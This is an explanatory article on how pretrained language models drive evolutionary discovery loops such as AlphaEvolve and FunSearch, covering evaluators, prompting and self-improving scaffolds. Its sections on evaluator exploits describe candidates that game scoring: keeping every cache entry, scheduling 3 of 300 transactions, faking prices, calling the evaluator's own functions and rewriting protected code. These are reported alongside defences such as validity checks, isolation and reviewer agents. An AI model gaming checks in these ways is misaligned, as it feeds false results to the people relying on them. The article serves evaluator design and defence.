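# How pretrained models are used in long-running, self-improving discovery loops

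## Pretrained models and discovery loops: the basic parts

A pretrained model, also called a foundation model, is a large neural network that a developer trains once on broad data and that people then reuse for many tasks. The models that matter most here are language models, which are trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large amount of text, including a lot of program code. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a prompt. A model is called frozen if its weights stay fixed after that.

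A discovery loop uses a pretrained model to search for something new, such as a better algorithm, a mathematical object or a design. The model receives a description of the problem and some earlier attempts, and returns a new attempt, called a candidate, which is usually a program. An evaluator, often a short piece of ordinary code, scores the candidate. The loop stores the result and uses stored results in later prompts. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind at Google DeepMind that found new matrix multiplication algorithms and a better scheduling rule for Google's data centres.

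### Why a model can replace random mutation

Loops that vary programs and keep the good ones are much older than language models. Genetic programming, a branch of evolutionary computation, does this by altering programs at random. This has always been its weak point, because a small random change to program text usually breaks the program. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) explains that changing code character by character also creates a combinatorial explosion of possible edits. Most practitioners therefore supplied larger building blocks by hand, such as complete if/else statements, which made the search workable but limited it to programs that those blocks could express.

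*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) uses a code model to make the change instead. This "diff model" learned from edits that programmers had saved to the code-sharing site GitHub, each with a short description of its purpose. Given a file and a description, the model predicts an edit.

To compare the diff model with random mutation, they took a function that computes the parity of four bits and inserted up to five bugs (four misnamed variables and a wrong modulus). A single mutation had to repair all the bugs. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and none of 100,000 trials succeeded with all five. The diff model, with only 300 million parameters, could still repair all five in one step. Simple arithmetic explains most of the gap. If a random edit has a one in a hundred chance of fixing each bug, and the five repairs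 are independent, one edit in ten billion fixes them all. Programmers who correct a variable name tend to correct it throughout, so their repairs are not independent, and the diff model reproduces this pattern.

The test favors the model, because programmers correct bugs like these every day. FunSearch, a 2023 Google DeepMind system, provides evidence from a real mathematical search. According to *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), its developers could not find the same constructions with a genetic algorithm based on random mutations, a SAT solver (a program that decides systems of logical constraints), or a different language model. The last failure suggests that the choice of model mattered too. However, *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models* (2023) found that patches written by language models were less diverse than those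 from standard mutation, so a loop that relies on a model may need some other source of variety.

### The loop, and one round of it

In outline, the loop is short:

```
archive = [start_program with its score]
repeat until the budget is spent:
    parent, examples = select(archive)
    prompt    = build_prompt(task, parent, examples)
    candidate = model(prompt)
    output    = run(candidate, time_limit)
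    score     = evaluator(output)
    archive.add(candidate, score, parent)
```

Only the fifth line has to involve the pretrained model. The rest can be conventional software that somebody writes in advance.

A standard test problem makes the steps concrete. The task is to pack 26 circles, of any sizes, into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. If circle i has its centre at (xᵢ, yᵢ) and radius rᵢ > 0, the problem is:

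```
maximize    r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₆
subject to  rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ  and  rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ     for every circle i
            (xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)²        for every pair i < j
```

The first constraint keeps each circle inside the square and the second prevents overlap. An answer is a list of 78 numbers, and a computer can check almost instantly that all 26 circles are inside the square and that none of the 325 pairs overlap. Finding the best answer is hard because very many arrangements are locally optimal, meaning that no small movement improves them even though a quite different arrangement scores higher. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) reports that the best known sum was 2.634 in 2012, that AlphaEvolve raised it to 2.63586, and that ShinkaEvolve later reached 2.63598. Evaluators differ slightly in how much overlap they allow (AlphaEvolve's allows none), so the last digits of published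 scores may not be comparable.

Suppose the archive contains one program, which draws 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid and puts the 26th in the gap between four of them. The gap fits a circle of radius 0.1 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.0414, so the program scores 2.5414.

With only one program to choose from, the loop selects that one and builds a prompt from the task, the program and its score. Real prompts for this problem add advice or instructions. The prompt in *SeaEvo* (2026) tells the model that it is an expert in circle packing, gives 2.635 as the figure to match, and mentions that dense regions often follow hexagonal patterns. The prompt in *Helix* (2026) asks for targeted search-and-replace edits and forbids a full rewrite.

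Suppose the model returns an edit that runs a numerical optimizer to rearrange the ten circles in one corner of the square, a block with sides of 0.6 that contains nine grid circles and the small extra one. Packomania, an online table of the best known packings, lists a sum of radii of 1.5910 for ten circles in a unit square. If the optimizer finds that arrangement, the corner contributes 0.6 × 1.5910 = 0.9546. The other sixteen circles contribute 1.6, so the new total is 2.5546. The evaluator confirms that no circles overlap, since any overlap would reduce the score to zero regardless of the sum. The loop then saves the program with its score and a pointer to its parent, and the next round can build on either the new program or the parent.

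*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons to ask the model for a program rather than for 78 numbers directly. Many good mathematical objects have short descriptions in code, so a search over programs tends to skip the many messy arrangements that no simple program produces. A model call also takes far more computation than moving a circle slightly, but if the candidate is itself a search procedure, one call can start a search that quickly tries millions of arrangements.

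Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, ran a minimal version of this loop on a home computer for twelve circle counts, including 26. The run took about eight hours and cost $27.72 in model fees. Starting from a simple solver, the model (Claude Fable 5.1) made fourteen proposals. The loop adopted eight as improvements and rejected five, and the remaining one contained no usable code. The sum over all twelve problems rose from 59.39 to 59.98, with nearly all of the gain in the first five rounds. For 26 circles, the run equalled the record or came within a millionth of it.

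Sander's main result is ten new Packomania records for packings of 101 to 114 circles. His results table shows that the starting solver had already beaten all ten previous records before the model made its first proposal. The loop then improved the total across the twelve problems by about one per cent. The new records therefore reflect the weakness of the old entries more than the model's contribution.

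### Three kinds of loop

In Sander's run the solver changed from round to round, while the model and the code around it stayed as they were. Other loops change those as well. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey, provide a convenient notation for the difference. They write an agent as

A = (θ, Σ)

where θ stands for the model's weights and Σ for the scaffold, meaning everything that connects the model to its task. The scaffold has four parts: prompts, memory, tools, and control logic such as scheduling and safety limits. Some authors call it a harness. With a subscript t for the round, loops fall into three kinds:

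| What changes during the run | Weights | Scaffold | Self-improving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the candidates | θ fixed | Σ fixed | No |
| The scaffold too | θ fixed | Σₜ → Σₜ₊₁ | Yes |
| The weights too | θₜ → θₜ₊₁ | Σ fixed or changing | Yes |

The archive has to be classified too, because it grows in all three and looks like a kind of memory. Ren and colleagues distinguish an agent's lasting configuration from the temporary state it builds up during a task and then discards. By that distinction, the stored candidates are part of the run's state, and the rules for storing and retrieving them are part of Σ. A loop that only fills its archive is therefore not self-improving, even if its thousandth candidate is far better than its first.

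Whether a system changes its scaffold can depend on how users configure it. AlphaEvolve normally leaves its scaffold alone, but Novikov and colleagues describe an option that changes part of Σ: the model also writes instructions for future prompts, and the system evolves these in a separate database. Agents that rewrite their own source code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, go much further. Systems of the third kind usually use test-time training, which updates the weights on candidates that the run has produced. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse than weight changes, which they describe as more expensive and as affecting behaviour globally.

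"Self-improving" in this sense describes what a loop modifies. It does not guarantee that the modified agent is better, let alone better at making the next modification. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey not yet peer reviewed, that repeated optimization does not by itself amount to recursive improvement. According to the survey, existing studies show agents retaining useful changes and, in limited settings, getting better at producing them, but do not show that improvement reliably accelerates.

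### One model in several roles

The pseudocode calls the model once per round, but many systems call it more often, for different jobs. In AlphaEvolve, language models write the candidates. They can also draft instructions for later prompts and grade qualities that are hard to express in code, such as simplicity. Other scaffolds have a model summarize what earlier rounds found. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) use a single fixed model to look for limitations in the source code of an agent's own scaffold, propose changes, implement each one, compare the results and merge those that fit together.

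The same set of weights can propose solutions, judge them, take notes and edit its own scaffold, so a weakness in those weights can recur in every role. For example, a model with an unwarranted bias toward symmetrical packings would mostly propose symmetrical ones. When judging elegance, it would score asymmetrical ones lower. It would then record in its notes that asymmetry had not helped, and include that advice when it rewrote its prompts.

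A judge catches fewer of a proposer's errors when the two share weaknesses. Suppose a proposer makes a certain error in 10% of its candidates. If the judge has unrelated weaknesses and misses the error 10% of the time, 1% of all candidates contain the error and pass. If the judge misses exactly the errors that the proposer makes, the figure is 10%, the same as with no judge. Real systems presumably lie somewhere in between.

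In the circle problem, the evaluator is a few lines of geometry, so it cannot share the model's blind spots. Even a crude outside check can matter a great deal. The coding-agent system just described doesn't use task scores to guide its changes, but it does apply fixed tests to check whether a modified agent compiles, loads and runs. When its developers removed the filter that discards invalid modifications, performance collapsed.

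### From proof to test

The strictest standard for accepting a self-modification long predates these systems. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code if it first proves the rewrite useful. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known of its environment, and a utility function, typically the expected sum of future rewards. The searcher generates possible rewrites, each paired with a proof. It carries out a rewrite only if it finds a proof that switching now yields more utility than keeping the current code.

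Keeping the current code includes the option to continue searching for a better one. A rewrite that passes is therefore better than the alternatives that further search might find, which is why Schmidhuber can call it globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the available resources.

The guarantee is useful only when the machine can find a proof. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. A proof may be out of reach because the machine's axioms are too weak, a limit that follows from Gödel's incompleteness results, or because it runs out of time or memory. For practical questions, such as whether a new prompt will help an agent fix software bugs, nobody has axioms from which a proof could start.

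Discovery loops replace the proof with a test, which takes far less effort but shows only that a candidate did well on the cases tried. *Evolution through Large Models* used this approach. Besides the bug-fixing comparison, Lehman and colleagues ran a loop that started from one mediocre hand-written design for a simulated walking robot and generated hundreds of thousands of working Python programs that build such robots. This domain was absent from the model's training data. They also fine-tuned the diff model on its own successful edits, so their system is an early example of a loop that changes θ.

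FunSearch, published by Romera-Paredes and colleagues in 2023, applied a loop to the open mathematical problem of how large a cap set can be in a given number of dimensions. A cap set is a collection of points, with every coordinate equal to 0, 1 or 2, in which no three distinct points sum to zero modulo 3. The model wrote a short function that gives each point a priority, and a fixed greedy procedure used the priorities to build a set. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) recounts that this produced a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous best had 496.

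People contributed more to FunSearch's success than the outline of the loop suggests. Its developers say in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that they read the evolved programs, noticed symmetries in the solutions, and restricted the search to solutions with those symmetries. The narrower search soon led to the largest improvement in twenty years to the lower bound on cap set size.

AlphaEvolve followed in 2025. It evolves whole files of up to several hundred lines using thousands of samples from its model, whereas FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples. AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which was 56 years old.

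### What "long-horizon" means

A long-horizon run lasts from hours to weeks and consists of many rounds that depend on one another. Each round passes state to the next, which may be held in the archive, a modified scaffold or updated weights. This dependence is essential, so independent sampling doesn't qualify, even though it can use just as much computing time. Independent sampling means generating many fresh candidates with the model and keeping the best. No attempt builds on another, so all of them could run at once.

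The number of rounds can overstate how far a run has built on itself. A better measure is the length of the winning lineage, the chain of parents from the best program back to the starting one. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of 100 rounds each, across four open-source systems. The median lineage was six steps long on mathematical problems and four on competitive programming problems, and most of the budget went into branches that contributed nothing to the final result. Longer lineages do occur, such as the 15 successive mutations that produced AlphaEvolve's program for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices.

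## Stating the problem and writing the evaluator

Before a discovery loop can start, somebody has to turn a question into something that code can score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that users of AlphaEvolve supply. The problem statement describes the goal in ordinary language and goes into the prompts. The starting program is usually a naive solution, like the grid of 26 circles. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluator, which can return several scores for each candidate.

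The problem statement and the evaluator together define the search space, the set of possible candidates. If they differ, the loop follows the evaluator, because it keeps whatever scores well. Georgiev and colleagues saw this with a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on an n × n grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. They prompted AlphaEvolve for a construction that works for every n, but their evaluator tested only values of n that were perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for those values, but its results for other values were inconsistent.

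### How users revise the goal

Bäuerle and colleagues at Google DeepMind followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve on their own research problems for three months. The mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments, and Bäuerle's team studied their interviews, messages and system logs.

Participants usually ran more than one experiment on a problem. Most wrote a short description, let an AI assistant draft the starting program and evaluator, ran a quick test and corrected what looked wrong. One typical participant did a series of short runs before starting runs that lasted several days. Bäuerle and colleagues use the term "intentmaking" for this process, in which users work out what they want by watching how the system responds to their first attempt to describe it.

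Many of the revisions concerned partial credit. One participant wanted to find the fewest hyperplanes (flat surfaces in a space of many dimensions) that together slice every edge of a shape. The score rewarded only complete solutions, so near misses scored no better than hopeless attempts. The score could have rewarded candidates for slicing most of the edges, but the participant pointed out that slicing 99% of them is a very different problem from slicing them all. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a large penalty for missed edges, so that the loop could build on imperfect arrangements while still ranking complete ones first.

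The evaluator for the tiling problem also used a penalty. It rejected overlapping tiles outright and otherwise computed

score = number of tiles + Σᵢ |1 − rᵢ| + Σⱼ |1 − cⱼ|

where rᵢ and cⱼ are the numbers of uncovered squares in row i and column j, and lower scores are better. A penalty like this needs careful weighting. One large tile over the whole grid breaks the rule in every row and column, yet it scores 2n + 1. The simplest valid tiling uses 2n − 2 tiles, so it beats this useless answer by only three points.

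In other cases the results show that the evaluator tests the wrong conditions. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) wanted to reduce the memory a language model needs for long texts. They looked for a rule for discarding entries from the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token. Their first four versions of the problem measured accuracy after discarding 12% of the cache. Scores rose from 76.9 to 85.5, but when they discarded 83% instead, the latest rule fell about 40 points behind existing methods. They then evaluated at 83% and gave candidates different information about each token. The new starting program scored about 91.2 before the loop changed anything, and the loop added about 0.2.

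### Kinds of evaluator

Evaluators differ in what they cost, how noisy they are and how easily a candidate can get a high score without doing the task.

| Kind | Cost per candidate | Noise | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | Usually low | None | A condition is missing or only approximate |
| Simulator | Low to high | Often none | The simulator accepts things the real system would not |
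| Benchmark score | Grows with the number of test cases | Sampling error | Candidates fit the test cases, or break unstated rules |
| Model as judge | At least one model call | High | Wording can mislead the model |

An exact check tests the conditions that define a correct answer, as the circle-packing evaluator does, but it can accept a wrong answer if it doesn't cover those conditions fully. For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere and the evaluator tests only a thousand points, a candidate can be negative between them and still pass. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve exploited such approximations.

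Closing such gaps can take a lot of work. One of their problems was to find the largest solid object that can move through a corridor with two turns. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of steps, so they divided the object into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This guaranteed a volume of at least 1.81, slightly below their estimate of 1.84.

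An evaluator can use a simulator when testing the real system would be slow or expensive. In CloudCast, a common test problem, the goal is to find a cheap way to send data between cloud data centres, and a simulator calculates the cost. The calculation is repeatable, but it depends on the simulator's assumptions and on which inputs the simulator accepts.

Benchmark scores average performance over a set of test cases. They suit tasks with no single correct answer, but a loop that compares thousands of candidates on the same cases tends to pick some that scored well by luck or that fit those cases too closely. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The evolved probes improved on the starting program's test metrics by less than the developers expected.

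Using a model inside the evaluator creates a conflict between cost and reliability. Georgiev and colleagues tried a game in which each candidate program had to identify hidden mathematical functions, partly by questioning a model that had been given the answer. Testing one program on about a hundred functions took hundreds of model calls, so they could afford only a very cheap model. The loop soon found phrasings that made the model reveal the function. Restricting the model to "yes" or "no" seemed to work better, but the model still gave many wrong answers, especially about complicated functions.

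Noise can also misdirect a search, even without an exploit. In a logic puzzle from the same experiments, cheap models played three guards who had to answer questions according to fixed rules. AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should have earned $110 every time, but it averaged $83 because the guards misunderstood the questions. Although the puzzle was already solved, the loop went on to optimize the wording of the questions for those particular models, which raised the average to $94.

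### Cheap tests before costly ones

Most candidates are worse than their parents, and a short test is often enough to show it. Staged evaluation therefore runs the shortest test first and sends only the candidates that pass to the next one.

Poudel and colleagues evaluate candidate programs in three stages. The first checks that the program is valid Python and loads, and nearly every candidate passes. The second runs the program on 2% of a benchmark of long-text tasks and requires a score of at least 45, which 30 to 40% of the candidates achieve. The third uses a larger share of the benchmark, 10% in one setting, and only programs that pass it can enter the archive.

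If 35% of candidates pass the second stage, the average candidate uses 0.02 + 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.055 of the benchmark. That is about half of what the average would be if every candidate took the third test, and about one-eighteenth of the full benchmark. The size of the saving therefore depends heavily on which alternative the loop is compared with. Poudel and colleagues report a roughly eightfold saving for their longest run, in which about 12% of proposals reached the archive.

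Short tests can give misleading scores. If the loop discards any candidate that scores below 45 on a random sample of 100 questions, it has about a 14% chance of discarding one that would answer half of all possible questions correctly.

A threshold can also keep a search that starts badly from improving. Poudel and colleagues began one run with a rule very different from the successful ones. The best candidate in 500 rounds scored 6.2, and candidates needed 45 to enter the archive, so the loop could not build on small improvements among them.

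### How one exploit takes over a run

An evaluator exploit is a candidate that scores well without doing the intended task. It is a form of reward hacking, but it can be unintentional, as when a careless edit happens to raise the score. One faulty result among thousands can matter more in a discovery loop than in ordinary software testing, because the loop builds on its highest-scoring candidates.

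Suppose the genuine programs in an archive score between 80 and 90, and a new candidate scores 500 by skipping most of the work.

1. The evaluator accepts the result, and the loop records a new best program.
2. High scorers are the most likely parents, so the exploit soon appears in many prompts.
3. The model sees a program with an outstanding score and a request to improve it. It usually keeps the part that produces the score, and the children inherit the exploit.
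4. The children fill the top of the archive. A genuine improvement from 90 to 91 now ranks below all of them and rarely becomes a parent.

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) warn in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* that this can make the rest of a search effectively meaningless.

In experiments by Poudel and colleagues, each candidate program had to select a limited number of cache entries to keep. In two runs, an edit removed the code that applied this limit, so the program kept every entry. The evaluator did not count the entries, and both programs scored 95.6, the same as a model with no compression. In a later run of 1,500 rounds, the loop found a genuine rule in round 1,073 that scored 90.7, close to the score of their best rule. By round 1,264, another program that kept every entry had replaced it as the best result. Staged evaluation did not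 catch this program, because it scored about 96 in both of the stages that measure quality.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) provide the most systematic evidence in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They examined 600 runs of 200 rounds each, covering five tasks and three search methods, and compared the results with independent sampling. One task was to schedule 300 transactions for the highest throughput. The best program appeared to beat independent sampling by a factor of 5.06, but it had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the evaluator had accepted the result.

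In the worst affected run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score as that exploit. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, the advantage of the search method used in that run fell from 5.06 to 1.02 at equal token cost, level with the other two methods on that task.

Only 3 of the 120 runs on this task had ended with such a program. An exploit this rare can still become the published result, because researchers commonly report the best of many runs. If 2.5% of runs end in an exploit that outscores every genuine program, a team that reports the best of 40 independent runs has a 64% chance of reporting an exploit (1 − 0.975⁴⁰).

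The CloudCast task shows that an evaluator can contain several loopholes. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) calculated the score as 1/(1 + cost), with the cost in dollars. Genuine programs scored at most about 0.01, which corresponds to a cost of $99, but some candidates scored above 0.015, which corresponds to less than $66. When the researchers read the code, they found programs that located the evaluator's functions while running, tested several answers with them and submitted the best. Oved and colleagues found two other exploits in their version of the task. Some programs delivered no data, and others supplied false prices that the simulator used to calculate the cost.

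An early public case of a flawed evaluator involved the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. It used a loop to write faster code for Nvidia's graphics chips. The company reported very large speedups, but outside programmers who tried the code found that some were false. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some programs avoid the correctness check.

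### Validating outputs and protecting the evaluator

The simplest remedy is to check that an output is complete and valid before scoring it. Poudel and colleagues changed their evaluator to count the selected entries and exclude violations from the ranking as invalid output. They also repaired the two programs that had scored 95.6 and retested them, this time discarding 88% of the cache. The repaired programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, while the best genuine rule scored 84.6.

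In their audit, Oved and colleagues found no exploits among the 240 winning programs for the two tasks whose evaluators validate their own output, circle packing and a geometry problem about placing points in a triangle. Both tasks have short, complete lists of conditions. Such a list is harder to write for a scheduler or a cloud network, where a designer may not think of a condition until a candidate violates it.

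A validity check also needs protection from the candidates. In Poudel and colleagues' long run, comments in the starting program marked some of the code as off limits. The loop's software did not enforce these comments and its standard prompt did not mention them, so the model rewrote the protected code. Poudel and colleagues recommend automatically rejecting any edit outside the permitted region. Because some CloudCast programs called the evaluator's functions, a further precaution is to run candidates in a separate process where they cannot reach those functions.

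### Re-running the winners

Researchers can also rerun the winning programs under separate code that checks the result directly. Oved and colleagues went through each run in order and tested a program only if its score would beat the best score verified so far. This took about six tests per run, compared with 200 to check every program.

The second check has to use different information from the first. Rerunning the CloudCast programs with false prices produced the same false bills, and the programs also passed the delivery check. Oved and colleagues caught them only by comparing the network data each program submitted with the data it had received.

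A cruder method is to discard implausibly high scores. For 26 circles packed in a unit square, the total area πΣrᵢ² cannot exceed 1, so the sum of the radii is at most √(26/π), or about 2.88, and any higher score must be wrong. For CloudCast, Sakarvadia and colleagues set a limit of 0.015 after inspecting the results, and a real breakthrough above it would also have been discarded. Neither limit catches exploits that score below it.

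Checks after a run can correct the reported result, but they cannot recover the rounds the loop spent on descendants of an exploit. To avoid wasting those rounds, the loop has to check each candidate before adding it to the archive.

### Asking another model to look for exploits

Several systems use a model to look for exploits that fixed rules might miss. The AlphaEvolve interface includes a critique agent that reviews the setup before a run starts. The agent's prompt lists exploits the development team had already seen. Users can also run a short local test of the starting program and evaluator and look at the scores and pictures it produces.

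Bäuerle and colleagues report that the critique agent caught common problems early, but exploits remained frequent during runs. In one exploit, a candidate defined a new list type in which "length" had a different meaning. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." The researchers acknowledge limited evidence for how well their support tools work. The study also had no comparison group without the critique agent, so it cannot show how many exploits the agent prevented.

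A model can instead check each candidate before it runs. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes training a model to do machine learning tasks. During training, some programs shuffled the sample answers and submitted them. The developers added a judge model that reads the code first. If it detects an exploit, the program doesn't run and receives a reward of −0.5. This saves compute, but the judge has to recognize the exploit from the code alone.

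In Vesper, the system that Ishibashi and colleagues built, a second agent reads each candidate's code after scoring and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper bars programs flagged as exploits from becoming parents. Ishibashi and colleagues tested it on the 26-circle problem with two runs per condition and 40 million tokens per run. Without the reviewer, the stronger model produced candidates with scores above ten billion. The results below come from runs in which agents could not consult records of earlier attempts. For runs without a reviewer, the best score excludes anything above 3.

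| Model writing the candidates | Reviewer | Average number of candidates | Flagged as exploits | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that the reviewer helped the stronger model, but its best score was the same with and without one. When agents could consult earlier attempts, the reviewer flagged 16.6% of the stronger model's candidates, and the best score was lower with the reviewer (2.63110) than without it (2.63599). The weaker model produced no flagged exploits, so reviewing its work wasted tokens. For this problem, a rule that rejects any score above 3 does the same job with almost no compute. A reviewing agent is more useful on tasks where nobody knows which scores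 are impossible, but this experiment did not test such a task.

An exploit does not always ruin a search. In the stronger model's runs, the loop found a packing that slightly beat AlphaEvolve's even though the archive contained absurd scores.

It remains unclear which models need the most supervision. Ishibashi and colleagues found exploits only with their stronger model and argue that detection becomes more necessary as models become more capable. *Frontis-MA1* reports the problem mainly in its smaller models, which were failing at difficult tasks. When Oved and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the transaction exploit disappeared, and all 118 winning programs they checked scheduled every transaction. However, three CloudCast winners still misreported their prices.

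## Choosing the pretrained model and asking it for changes

Once the evaluator works, the designer has to choose a model and decide how to ask it for candidates. To show how AlphaEvolve asks, Novikov and colleagues give an example in which the loop improves a program that trains an image classifier.

### One AlphaEvolve proposal

The user puts special comments around the parts of the program that AlphaEvolve may change. In the example, these parts include the neural network but not the function that computes the scores. One round has five steps.

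1. AlphaEvolve draws a parent and some other stored programs from the archive.
2. It puts their code and scores into a prompt. The example shows an earlier program with an accuracy of 79.6%, and then the parent, which reaches 86.2%. The earlier program is a plain network. The parent adds three residual blocks, groups of layers with a shortcut around them, so the model can see what distinguishes the better program. The prompt also contains formatting rules and a request for a new idea.
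3. The model replies with a short explanation and two edits. One edit replaces the three blocks with six. The other switches to an optimizer that penalizes large weights, which should help the classifier with images it has not seen.
4. Each edit consists of a passage of old code and the new code to put in its place. AlphaEvolve finds the exact old passage in the parent and substitutes the new one.
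5. The evaluator runs the new program, which means training the larger network, and AlphaEvolve stores the program with its scores.

The model's explanation is only a prediction. Six blocks could turn out worse than three, and the loop tests this by training the network. Many rounds run at the same time, so one slow evaluation does not hold up the others. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a stricter last step, in which only correct programs with high scores return to the archive.

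Users can add equations, code or whole papers as background. Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration* warns that this material goes into every request and that the edits get worse when a prompt exceeds about 200,000 tokens. By default, the prompt includes only the code the model may change. Including the rest of the program uses more tokens, but Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* recommends it for problems that require reasoning about a complex structure.

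### What each part of AlphaEvolve contributes

Novikov and colleagues performed ablations on AlphaEvolve, removing one part at a time, using two mathematical tasks. One was finding ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications, and the other was the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one.

| Part removed | What the loop did instead | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
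| Evolution | Gave the model the same starting program every time | Both |
| Problem context | Left the background material out of the prompt | Both |
| Evolved instructions | Used only instructions written by people | Matrices |
| Stronger model | Used one small model for everything | Matrices |
| Changes to the whole file | Let the model change only the loss function | Matrices |

Every removal made the results worse, and Novikov and colleagues describe each part's contribution as significant. They plot the results as curves averaged over three runs but do not state the size of any effect.

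The result for whole-file changes makes sense because AlphaEvolve's best-known matrix program came from changes to the optimizer, the starting values and the loss function, and a loop restricted to the loss function could have made only the last of these. The small-model test is harder to interpret because AlphaEvolve normally uses a mix of a small and a large model. The test shows that the mix beats the small model alone, but not whether it beats the large model alone.

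The benefit of evolution also varies between tasks. Sakarvadia and colleagues built twelve simple scaffolds and compared them, at equal token cost, with repeated requests to improve the same starting program. The scaffolds usually did better on a route-planning problem with 100 cities, but repeated requests usually did better on circle packing. On every task, several scaffolds did better than repeated requests, but not the same ones each time.

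### How large a change to ask for

Editing a program requires less output from the model than rewriting it completely. To change 10 lines of a 400-line program, the model writes about 20 lines of code, ten old and ten new, instead of 400. The rest of the program stays the same, so the model cannot damage working code by copying it incorrectly. However, an edit fails if the old passage does not match the program exactly, and a change of strategy may need many edits that all have to fit together. AlphaEvolve therefore uses edits for larger programs and can have the model rewrite all the code when it is short or needs replacing.

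The scope of the change is a separate choice. In *SpecEvo*, Hieu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a loop that asks a strong model to combine ideas from several programs, repair a weakness in the best one, or introduce a strategy that the archive lacks. The loop chooses among these requests based on how long the search has gone without progress. To test this rule, they ran versions that always made the same request.

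| Request used throughout | Circles in a rectangle | Heilbronn triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Combine several programs | −2.7% | −0.8% |
| Repair the best program | −0.5% | −12.5% |
| Introduce a new strategy | −2.0% | −7.8% |

The figures are changes in average score relative to the normal system. The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The best fixed request for each problem was the worst for the other. Each setting had only three runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the results don't support a single best scope.

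### Mixing cheap and strong models

A cheap model produces more candidates than a strong one for the same money, but they are worse on average. AlphaEvolve therefore originally combined Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, for volume, with Gemini 2.0 Pro, for occasional better suggestions. In the current version, users can set each model's share of the requests.

SpecEvo uses a small open model, Qwen3-30B, to write nearly all the candidates. A strong model, GPT-5, writes five different starting programs and adds a new program at regular checkpoints. After each valid addition, the small model writes five variants of it. The small model also keeps a short note of what has worked and what has failed.

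Hieu and colleagues compared this arrangement with other ways of dividing 500 model calls. RelayEvolve starts with a cheap model and later hands its best programs to a strong one. LEVI uses the cheap model for refinements and the strong model for radical changes. The scores are averages of three runs.

| Strategy | Calls to the strong model | Circle packing | Heilbronn triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
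| Small model only | 0% | 2.265 | 0.015 |
| Random choice for each call | 49.9% | 2.500 | 0.023 |
| Small model first, strong model second | 50.0% | 2.500 | 0.028 |
| Choice based on recent improvements | 50.2% | 2.471 | 0.027 |
| RelayEvolve | 89.0% | 2.521 | 0.029 |
| LEVI | 3.2% | 2.544 | 0.031 |
| SpecEvo | 2.4% | 2.602 | 0.033 |

SpecEvo had the best average on five of the six tasks in this comparison, with only about 12 calls to the strong model. Two of the strategies that split the calls evenly made about 250 calls to a strong model and scored 2.500 on circle packing in every run. That is the sum of the radii in a five-by-five grid with no 26th circle, and it is lower than the 2.5414 of the simple starting program described earlier.

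The strong model's few calls had a large effect. In a separate analysis of SpecEvo's runs on mathematical tasks, 15.5% of new best results came either directly from the strong model or from the small model's changes to a program the strong model had written. The small model's notes also mattered. Removing them lowered the average score by 3.8% on the rectangle problem and 6.1% on the Heilbronn problem, while removing the strong model's interventions lowered it by 2.3% and 9.4%, respectively.

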